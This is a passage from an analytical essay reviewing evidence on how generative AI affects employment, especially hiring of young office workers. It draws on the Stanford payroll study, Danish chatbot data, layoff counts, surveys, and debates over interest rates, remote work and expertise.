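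Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not. Total hours at the workplaces that encouraged it changed by no more than 2% relative to the others, and staff who had worked there before chatbots arrived kept their hours. About 43% of workplaces encouraged use, so even if all of them had cut hours by 2%, hours in these occupations would have fallen by less than 1%, assuming those workplaces were of average size.

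Most users seem to have spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job. About 85% said they did. Some had new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output. This was true of 8% of users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots and about 17% of those whose employers promoted them. Users may also have overestimated how much time they saved, as the developers in METR's trial did. When asked whether chatbots had changed their earnings, 97.7% of users said no.

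Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support and, less clearly, office clerk jobs. Users who switched saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. I think this is weak evidence that chatbots raised their pay, because the comparison is with everyone who stayed employed, and people often change occupation for better pay. The switching itself fits the finding from customer support that AI helps newcomers most, although people who have just started a job may have more questions for a chatbot.

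The study has three limits. Its records stop in December 2024, before the arrival of the agents that now do much of the work in some offices. It compares users with non-users, so it would miss any effect that was the same for both, although the 11 occupations' share of all Danish hours and earnings held steady at about 20%. And a firm that stopped hiring because it expected AI to do the work later would not show up as an AI user. Young workers' employment did fall in several of the 11 occupations, but no more at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at others.

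An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. The new title puts more weight on the reorganisation of work, but the estimated effect on earnings and hours is still nil. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' four-country survey also reported little or no effect on employment, so the early evidence from two quite different methods agrees.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

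The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, the most for any November since 2022, as Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report*. They attributed 20,992 of these to AI, more than 16 times October's figure, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). In the first 11 months of the year, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than a year earlier.

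AI's share of announced job cuts rose to 21% this year from about 5% in the same months of 2025, partly because cuts with other causes halved. That drop was largely due to the government announcing far fewer cuts. The 2025 share is based on about 55,000 AI cuts, a figure calculated from the growth rate, out of a total of 1.17 million. If the total had stayed at 1.17 million, this year's AI cuts would make up 12% of it.

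Much of November's jump may also have come from one company. Procter & Gamble, based in Ohio, announced that it would use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio's announced cuts rose to 15,790, from 1,380 a year earlier. Product supply mostly means factories and warehouses, so many of the month's "AI" cuts were probably not office jobs, and they will take place over several years. Insurers, a better guide to office work, announced 5,711 cuts in November for all reasons, the most on record for the industry.

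Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said the companies citing AI now include insurers and consumer goods makers, and that they were building it into their long-term plans for organising work, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Even so, 142,393 is about one in 1,150 employed Americans, and the unemployment rate in October was 4.1%.

Employers have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role in job cuts. For example, a property company that loses a contract and cuts 12 office jobs might tell investors that AI made the jobs unnecessary, because that sounds better than admitting that a customer left. Another company might replace 12 clerks with software but call it a restructuring to avoid bad publicity. A third might let 12 people leave over two years without replacing them and never announce anything.

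Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger's firm and the labour data company Lightcast, under which a layoff plan that cites AI must name the work AI changes. For example, an outsider could check a company's claim that it needs 40 fewer clerks because software now reads the claims letters, but not a claim that it is becoming "AI-first".

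### What workers report

Jeff Dixon, a sociologist, commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026. In *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, Dixon reports that about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had won a promotion they linked to AI. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few had lost jobs.

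But 3% of the 163.2 million Americans in work in September is about 4.9 million people, as SmarterArticles (2026) calculates in *AI and the Jobs Never Posted*. That is 23 times the 214,218 job cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023. Some of the difference is real, because small firms rarely announce layoffs and Challenger's count leaves out cuts that employers explain in another way. Some is probably survey error. If one respondent in 100 ticked "yes" by mistake, that would account for a third of the 3%.

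The survey also excluded people without a job, whom AI would have hurt most, but including those looking for work would probably not change the result much. At an unemployment rate of 4.1%, about 7 million Americans are looking for work. In a 2025 survey of 139 people who had lost a job in the past year, 13% thought AI had played a part, according to Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI*. If the same share of the 7 million blamed AI, the overall figure would rise from 3% to about 3.4%. If half of them did, it would rise to about 5%. These estimates leave out people who have given up looking for work, and nobody knows how many of them blame AI.

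Workers often don't know why they lost a job. SmarterArticles describes a Gallup survey from February 2026 in which 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason. In a commercial survey in July, 53% of laid-off workers believed that AI had contributed, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it. The answer depends heavily on the wording of the question, since AI can contribute to a layoff without being the main reason.

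Workers fear far more job loss than these reports show. The average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, according to Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, while Dixon's 3% covers more than three years.

### Forecasts for 2030

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. His reasoning, set out in a January 2026 essay, is that earlier machines replaced particular skills, while AI is becoming a "general labor substitute for humans", so workers who lose one kind of office job would find AI already doing the next one they might try.

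Amodei's position has shifted since. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. For that to preserve every job, customers would have to want ten times as much work. This may happen with software, but a council committee that reads 16 reports a week will not start reading 160. In June he again suggested that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology.

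Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. The rate was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many vacancies as unemployed people. Most importantly, unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. There is no occupation in which Claude handles every task, so someone still has to direct it and catch its errors. He does not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by mid-2027, though he accepts that AI that automates innovation could change that. He also notes that hiring has weakened for young workers in exposed jobs.

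Unemployment figures leave out people who have stopped looking for work. According to SmarterArticles, the share of American adults in the labour force fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to 61.8% in September 2026, a difference of about 2.2 million people. Many of them have retired or gone back to study, so the fall isn't evidence against McCrory, but a clerk who lost her job and stopped looking for work would not show up in his figures.

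Amodei and McCrory could both be right, since McCrory's forecast covers one year and Amodei's runs to May 2030. Korinek, McCrory and colleagues worked out what three speeds of AI progress would mean for the US economy by the start of 2030, but they don't estimate how likely each one is. They define "knowledge workers" as people in management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62% of the workforce.

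| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Knowledge jobs, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Knowledge workers' pay compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
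| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range for unemployment. All three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026, when Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI can do 14% of tasks and is used for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of the economy's work. The scenarios differ little before 2027, so we would expect to see McCrory's reassuring data now in any of them, including the worst. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two would show how fast AI's abilities and use are growing.

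In the model, unemployment rises because people need time to change occupation. In the substantial scenario, about 25 of every 1,000 workers are displaced from knowledge work by 2030. Of these, 18 have found another kind of job and 7 have not, according to Anthropic's explainer. If firms are slow to cut pay, more of the damage comes as job losses.

The scenarios depend heavily on the assumed demand response of 0.5, which tilts the model towards fewer knowledge jobs from the start. Some of the economists who reviewed the work doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, or thought the modest one already understated what the data show. The model also leaves out recessions, so no one else in it loses a job when laid-off workers spend less.

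Office workers might do worse than the model's averages, because the model puts a secretary and a company lawyer in the same group, on the same wage. When sales and office workers lose a job and find another, 28% end up outside knowledge work, compared with 10% of managers and professionals. The model assumes that those who leave knowledge work immediately earn as much as experienced workers in their new occupation. In reality, displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10% to 20% less than before, and those who change occupation lose the most.

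## Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effect on the US labour market may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. When an office leaves a post unfilled, nobody loses a job, but the person it would have hired is often a beginner, since most experienced staff already have jobs.

### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms with more than 26 million workers in total. ADP also sponsors the Stanford University lab where the three researchers work. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026.

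They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, using the beta scores that GPT-4 assigned in a study by Eloundou and colleagues, and divided them into five groups. They then compared the number of workers of each age in each group with the number in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Employment across all ages grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the records show no mass job loss. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), which is the study's headline figure.

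About 57% of these young workers were in the two most exposed groups at the start. For every 1,000 of them, the changes look like this:

| | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026, if both had grown 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Less exposed occupations | 430 | 473 | 473 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | 1,100 |

The gap is 120 jobs, or 19% of 627. Only 63 of these jobs existed in 2022 and have since disappeared. The other 57 were never created, and they count as missing only if, without AI, the exposed occupations would have grown like the less exposed ones.

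That assumption could overstate the gap. Suppose 20 of the 43 extra workers in the less exposed occupations had wanted office jobs and settled for something else. Without them, the less exposed occupations would have grown by about 5%, and the gap would be about 16%.

Experienced staff show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups, within the range for the less exposed groups. The gap among young workers widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

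Hiring has slowed everywhere since 2022, but it has slowed more for young people in occupations exposed to AI. Young workers have also become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Any fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations therefore came from slower hiring rather than more departures.

The losses were concentrated where people use AI for automation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of Claude use to compare the shares of automation and augmentation in each occupation's tasks. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) in an occupation's automation share. The difference was about 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 50. Augmentation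 had no significant relation to young people's employment but was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. Newer Claude data gave a similar result for automation (about 8 points) but a mixed one for augmentation.

Starting salaries for young people in occupations exposed to AI changed in much the same way as those in other occupations, although the records cover only base pay, not bonuses or overtime. Employers are often reluctant to cut salaries, so they may be hiring fewer people at the usual rate instead.

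### Clerks, call centres and software developers

Cutbacks at software firms after the pandemic don't account for the whole gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, the estimate for 22- to 25-year-olds hardly changed, and it was only slightly smaller when they left out technology firms.

Among office jobs, customer service shows the clearest split by age. A monthly dashboard from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, last updated in July 2026, shows that employment has fallen noticeably among representatives aged 30 and under and grown among older ones. The pattern is similar for software developers. Employment trends differ little by age among stock clerks, whose work AI can do much less of.

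Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at occupations that people can't easily do from home. They didn't design this test to study clerical workers, but its AI-exposed occupations include bank tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. Young people's employment grew more slowly in the exposed occupations than in the unexposed ones. The result was similar in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, and there the slower growth extended to workers up to the age of 30.

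Clerical employment was already falling before ChatGPT, and a shrinking occupation tends to lose its youngest workers first, whatever the cause, because employers stop replacing people who leave. A fall in the number of 23-year-old file clerks is therefore weaker evidence that AI is reducing hiring than a fall in the number of 23-year-old call centre staff, because call centre employment was still growing worldwide until the end of 2023.

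Young women have fared worse than young men. About 44% of women in the payroll sample worked in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 32% of men. In those occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 4.5% a year among women and 2.5% a year among men since ChatGPT's release. Women's employment also grew more slowly than men's in the least exposed occupations, where AI is unlikely to be the cause. The lab attributes the AI-related difference mostly to the jobs women hold, not to worse treatment within the same kind of job.

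### Does the gap appear in other data?

Compared with the American economy, ADP's payroll sample overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI. Because it follows a fixed set of firms, it also leaves out new ones. If an insurer turns down a graduate and she joins a company founded last year, the data reflect the lost job at the insurer but omit her new one.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their payroll results with the American Community Survey, a large official household survey. In the payroll data, young people's employment grew 13 percentage points less between 2022 and 2024 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the difference was only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

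The payroll data and the survey show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ for education, health and public administration, where the payroll data show a gap of 7 points but young people's employment in the survey grew about 25 points *faster* in exposed occupations. Some of this difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. Still, the evidence that beginners are losing out is much stronger in banking than in local government.

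Official employer records show a gap too. In *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) ranked industries in each state by exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. The decline came mainly from a drop in hiring, which began immediately.

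The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because there were fewer young workers to measure hires against. For example, a firm with 100 young staff that hires 40 a year has a hiring rate of 40%. If its young staff fall to 88 and it hires 35, the rate is about 40% again. If people also leave at the old rate, employment stops falling but does not return to its former level. In the payroll data, by contrast, the gap was still widening in June 2026.

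Tucker's records are more complete than ADP's, but they classify people by industry, so a receptionist at a software company counts as exposed to AI, while a bookkeeper at a building firm probably does not. The association between exposure and fewer young workers held across most sectors, so software firms alone do not account for it.

Household surveys show weaker evidence of an effect. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic compared the quarter of US workers with the highest "observed exposure", a measure that counts actual use of Claude, with the 30% who had none. The two groups' unemployment rates have moved together since late 2022, though the method would detect only a difference of about one percentage point or more. Unemployment did not rise among young workers in exposed occupations.

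Massenkoff and McCrory then counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. Entry into the unexposed occupations stayed at about 2% a month, while entry into the most exposed ones fell by about half a percentage point, with the gap appearing in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, entry into exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a result that is only just statistically significant. People over 25 showed no such drop.

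Unemployment among office workers can stay flat while fewer beginners enter office jobs, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their previous occupation. A graduate who has never had a job is therefore not counted as an unemployed office worker, and if she goes back to study, she is not counted as unemployed at all. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* supports this explanation, attributing the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce into a job rather than to layoffs.

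Even so, a severe shortage of first jobs should eventually leave more graduates unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in June, July and August 2026, which they thought might be the first summer when enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Adding people who want a job but are not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion. But a graduate who takes a shop job because no office will hire her counts as employed, so the result does not rule out a change in the kinds of jobs graduates get.

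The Budget Lab at Yale University has been the most prominent sceptic. In October 2025 it found no visible relation between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment, and found that the mix of occupations had started to shift before AI was widespread. beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reproduces these findings. A later analysis reached the same conclusion about employment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

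The Yale and Stanford findings are compatible because beginners are a small part of the workforce. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford sample in 2022. If 120 jobs are missing for every 1,000 of these workers, that is about 0.9% of all jobs, a gap that could easily go unnoticed in a study of the whole workforce.

### Interest rates, the hiring boom and education

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The most exposed occupations differ from the least exposed in many ways, so the team adjusted for several of these differences to see which ones matter.

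The results below compare employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with records going back to 2018. Differences are in percentage points, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Difference | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
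| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Rising interest rates are a plausible explanation, because the US Federal Reserve started raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and firms tend to hire less when borrowing costs more. Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, are among those who raised this point, in *Looking for the Ladder*. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

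Adjusting for interest rates doesn't change the estimate, because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, are mostly the least exposed to AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity may miss how the sharp rate rises of 2022 affected offices in technology and finance. They based it on rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods.

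Other researchers do find a large role for interest rates. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk of unemployment in each group of occupations. People in occupations exposed to AI normally have a much lower risk than others, but that advantage shrank sharply from early 2022, as interest rates rose. ChatGPT's release appeared to have a large effect when the model left out interest rates, but the effect almost vanished when they were included.

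Their data also separate office and administrative support from computer occupations. In both, the risk rose a good deal between 2022 and 2025, but the rise began before ChatGPT and then levelled off or reversed. If AI were taking clerks' jobs, the risk should have kept climbing as the tools improved and spread.

This evidence is strong for clerks who lose a job but weak for beginners, who often cannot claim unemployment insurance because they have not yet worked. To study beginners, Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates. These gaps also opened before ChatGPT's release. Tucker takes a position between the two, and estimates that interest rate shocks account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment by mid-2025.

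The end of a pandemic boom could also explain part of the gap. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when people in them could keep working from home. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30 points on the same measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022. The other 17 points came afterwards and took relative employment well below its starting level. A correction can overshoot, but one that lasts more than three years after the boom has disappeared needs some further explanation.

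A general slowdown in hiring is harder to rule out, because it can reduce the number of young office workers most even if employers cut hiring equally everywhere. Suppose office workers all start at 22, warehouse workers all start at 18, employers hire 100 people a year for each job, and nobody quits. Each job then has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. If employers cut hiring for both jobs by a fifth from the start of 2023, the office job has 320 workers in that age group by the end of 2026, because all of them started after the cut. The warehouse job still has 400, because its workers of that age started before 2023. The office job therefore has 20% fewer young workers than the warehouse job without any effect from AI, while the number of workers in their forties is unchanged in both.

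Hiring has slowed across the board, as the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, notes in *Class of 2026*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in occupations that do not require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21, groups in which workers in exposed and unexposed jobs start at more similar ages. The sample of 18- to 21-year-olds is small, though, and its numbers fluctuate. A general slowdown also does not obviously explain why the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI for automation. This concentration is the best reason to think that AI plays some part.

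Job advertisements, however, suggest that AI is not replacing beginners in particular. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026) reports that advertisements for occupations exposed to AI began to fall behind before ChatGPT's release and stopped losing ground after 2023. Within those occupations, advertisements for junior and senior roles moved broadly in parallel, whereas junior advertisements should have fallen further if AI were replacing beginners in particular. But advertisements measure intended rather than actual hiring, and AI has made them easier to write, so employers may now post more jobs that they don't mean to fill.

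Adjusting for education changes the estimate more than any other adjustment in the table, cutting it in half. In the larger sample of firms with records since 2021, the estimate drops from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance. Which estimate is better depends on why education matters. Students who missed months of teaching during the pandemic may have left university less prepared, making employers warier of all recent graduates. If so, the adjustment is right and the smaller estimate is better. But AI may be replacing beginners because it is good at the textbook knowledge that degrees teach. In that case, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and the larger estimate is better.

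In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and exposure to AI made only a small difference. Where fewer than 30% do, exposure made a clear difference. Worse teaching during the pandemic could explain the decline in graduate jobs, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs that need no degree.

### Remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work explains more of the fall in junior hiring than AI does. Beginners learn a lot by sitting next to experienced colleagues. When a team works from home, managers find it harder to supervise beginners and colleagues answer fewer of their questions, so employers have more reason to hire experienced people. The paper cites research on software engineers, who received 18% more feedback when they sat near their colleagues.

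Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They scored each occupation for exposure to AI and for how easily people can do it from home. The two scores are strongly correlated (0.77). Software developers and management consultants score high on both, while electricians and janitors score low.

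When the AI and remote-work scores are considered separately, occupations two standard deviations higher on either one had a drop in the junior share of new hires about 5 percentage points larger by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler put both scores into the same model, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI shrank, often to almost nothing. They found the same kind of decline at firms and in regions that had actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022.

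Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different result from their payroll data. Adjusting for remote work reduces their 18 points only to 15. They copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a falling junior share of new hires. They think the disagreement comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and classify a hire as junior by the position and the person's career history, while the replication uses age. A 35-year-old starting a first office job could therefore count as junior by the first measure but not the second.

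Tellers, file clerks and receptionists rarely work from home, yet employment of young workers also weakened in jobs of this kind that are exposed to AI, so remote work cannot be the whole explanation. It may matter more for analysts and software developers. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign that unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

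Remote work and AI may also have acted together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate tasks in a form that a machine could read. For instance, a manager who once explained a task at a new clerk's desk now types the instructions and attaches the files, and she could send the same message to a chatbot. If so, the decline can't be neatly divided between remote work and AI, because neither would have had the same effect alone.

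### Looking inside firms

Comparing workers within one firm removes many of these problems. If an insurer freezes all hiring because interest rates have risen, comparing its young claims clerks with its young security guards removes the effect of the freeze. Early versions of the Stanford paper led with this kind of estimate, a relative decline of 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September 2025.

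The estimates from within firms have since become less certain. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the decline in these estimates became significant only in 2024, and that other factors were probably behind at least part of the earlier fall. A later start is easier to reconcile with AI as the cause, since few offices had changed how they worked by early 2023. After the team improved the way it matches job titles to occupations, the raw gap looked much the same, but the estimates from within firms became "more sensitive to specification choices" (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, 2026). They still point to a decline, but their precision depends on which firms the sample includes.

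The August 2026 revision therefore puts the 19% figure first, which needs no statistical model. But because the figure adjusts for nothing, it also includes the effects of everything else that happened to exposed occupations after 2022. The comparable earlier figure is the 15% for July 2025, so the three-point gap between 19% and the earlier 16% does not show how much the effect grew.

None of these estimates separates firms that use AI from firms that don't. The Stanford team can't do this because ADP removes the firms' names, so it compares states instead. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where they use it least. States with heavy AI use probably also have more technology firms and more remote work, so the comparison is only suggestive.

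Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, searched almost 200 million US job advertisements for jobs that involved building generative AI into the firm's work. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had advertised such a job. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These were only 3.7% of the 281,000 firms in the data, but they employed about 16% of the workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger used online CVs to count each firm's junior and senior staff.

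Junior employment followed parallel trends at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend. As in the payroll data, the cause was slower hiring, and junior staff at the adopters left less often than before. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in the adopters' advertisements for junior posts, which is direct evidence that the jobs were changing.

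Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel before 2023, which makes this better evidence than a comparison of occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that junior staff at adopters were no more sensitive to interest rate shocks than those elsewhere. Remote work could still explain the difference, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research showing that firms with more remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. Adopters are also much larger than other firms, and the method misses employers whose staff use chatbots without a specialist to set them up, as many small offices do.

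Junior employment at adopters started to fall in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. That is suspiciously fast, because hardly any firm could have reorganised its work by then. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers were acting on expectations. A firm may stop recruiting junior analysts because it thinks software will soon do their work. If it overestimated the technology, it will have to start recruiting again, and the fall may prove temporary. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that casts doubt on this explanation. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do came to think it could automate more office work, but they did not change their hiring plans.

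Evidence from outside the US is also mixed. In the UK, a study by Klein Teeselink, summarised by Lambert and Schindler, found that highly exposed firms cut employment, mainly in junior positions. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study found no extra loss of young workers' jobs at workplaces that had adopted chatbots, but it counts employers as adopters if they merely encourage staff to use chatbots, a much looser measure than Hosseini and Lichtinger's. Giving staff chatbots may barely change a clerk's job, while a firm that recruits a specialist to automate its paperwork has probably already decided that it needs fewer clerks.

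## If AI does the junior tasks, how do beginners learn the job?

Young people's employment has fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI, even though AI helps beginners most in many experiments. If a tool improves a new claims clerk's work more than her manager's, one would expect employers to want more new clerks.

Consultants and software developers show the same pattern as customer support agents and writers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and notes that, in the Boston Consulting Group trial, the weaker half of the consultants improved by about 43% with AI and the stronger half by 17%. In three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, and the less experienced developers gained most.

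Beginners don't always gain the most from AI. Records of more than 160,000 developers show productivity gains mainly among the experienced. In Kenya, AI business advice helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly. In a university debating competition, the stronger debaters gained more. Beginners probably gain most when they can use the AI's answer almost unchanged, as with a reply to a customer, and less when they have to judge it, as a shopkeeper must when deciding which advice suits her shop.

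### Why the gains don't protect the jobs

Experiments that compare beginners with and without AI don't measure how a beginner compares with the other people an employer could choose for the work, since those people have AI too.

Suppose a housing officer can write a committee paper herself or give it to a trainee. An hour of her time costs the council £40 and an hour of the trainee's costs £15. She spends 45 minutes correcting anything the trainee writes. The figures are invented:

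| | Officer writes it | Trainee writes it, officer corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 hours (£160) | 8 hours plus 45 minutes (£150) |
| With AI | 1 hour 45 minutes (£70) | 3 hours plus 45 minutes (£75) |

AI cuts the trainee's time by 63% and the officer's by 56%. But giving the trainee the paper is now the more expensive option, because correcting her draft still takes 45 minutes. Writing the paper takes the officer an hour longer than correcting the trainee's draft, so a council whose officers have no spare hours may still want the trainee to write it.

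How AI affects beginners' learning also depends on the kind of knowledge it supplies. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, describes codified knowledge as explicit rules and procedures that people can pass on in manuals, books and databases. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is hard to put into words, so people learn it by working beside someone who has it. In investment banking, for example, filling in a financial model is largely standardised, but choosing the right model and noticing an anomaly that the usual checks miss take judgement.

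A chatbot gives codified knowledge to anyone who asks. This brings a novice closer to the level of someone who has studied the manual. It also gives an experienced worker, who already has the tacit knowledge, much of what she used to need a novice for.

The payroll data fit this account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. But occupations that rely on codified knowledge also tend to employ many graduates, so anything else that hurt recent graduates could produce part of the same pattern.

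AI can learn tacit knowledge from examples, as the customer support assistant did from the best agents' chats. Tacit knowledge therefore protects experienced staff best where nobody has recorded them using it, such as on a visit to a tenant's flat.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

AI can also change who qualifies for a job. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two kinds of American clerk whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018:

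| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Jobs in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Change in real hourly pay | +39% | −13% |

Software took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them with problem-solving. Fewer people could do that work, and those who could earned more. Inventory clerks lost their most skilled tasks, such as working out prices, and kept the counting and stocking. More people could do those tasks, and pay fell.

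Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They scored each task by how specialised the vocabulary in its description was, reasoning that rare technical words indicate expertise. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerk jobs could also have fallen because the clerks' productivity outgrew the demand for their work.

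Proofreading is a chore for a professor but skilled work for an editorial assistant. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) applies this distinction to software engineers. AI that writes code takes over the routine part of a senior engineer's job and leaves her more time for design, but it also takes over the main thing a junior engineer had to offer.

Autor and Thompson expect pay for junior engineers to fall, though their numbers might rise because the job needs less training. But in payroll records so far, employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen, while their base pay has changed much less. The lost tasks may matter more than the lower entry bar. In Autor and Thompson's data, occupations that lost tasks tended to lose jobs, while those whose required expertise fell tended to gain them, so the change in employment depends on which effect is stronger.

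### Education and skill with AI

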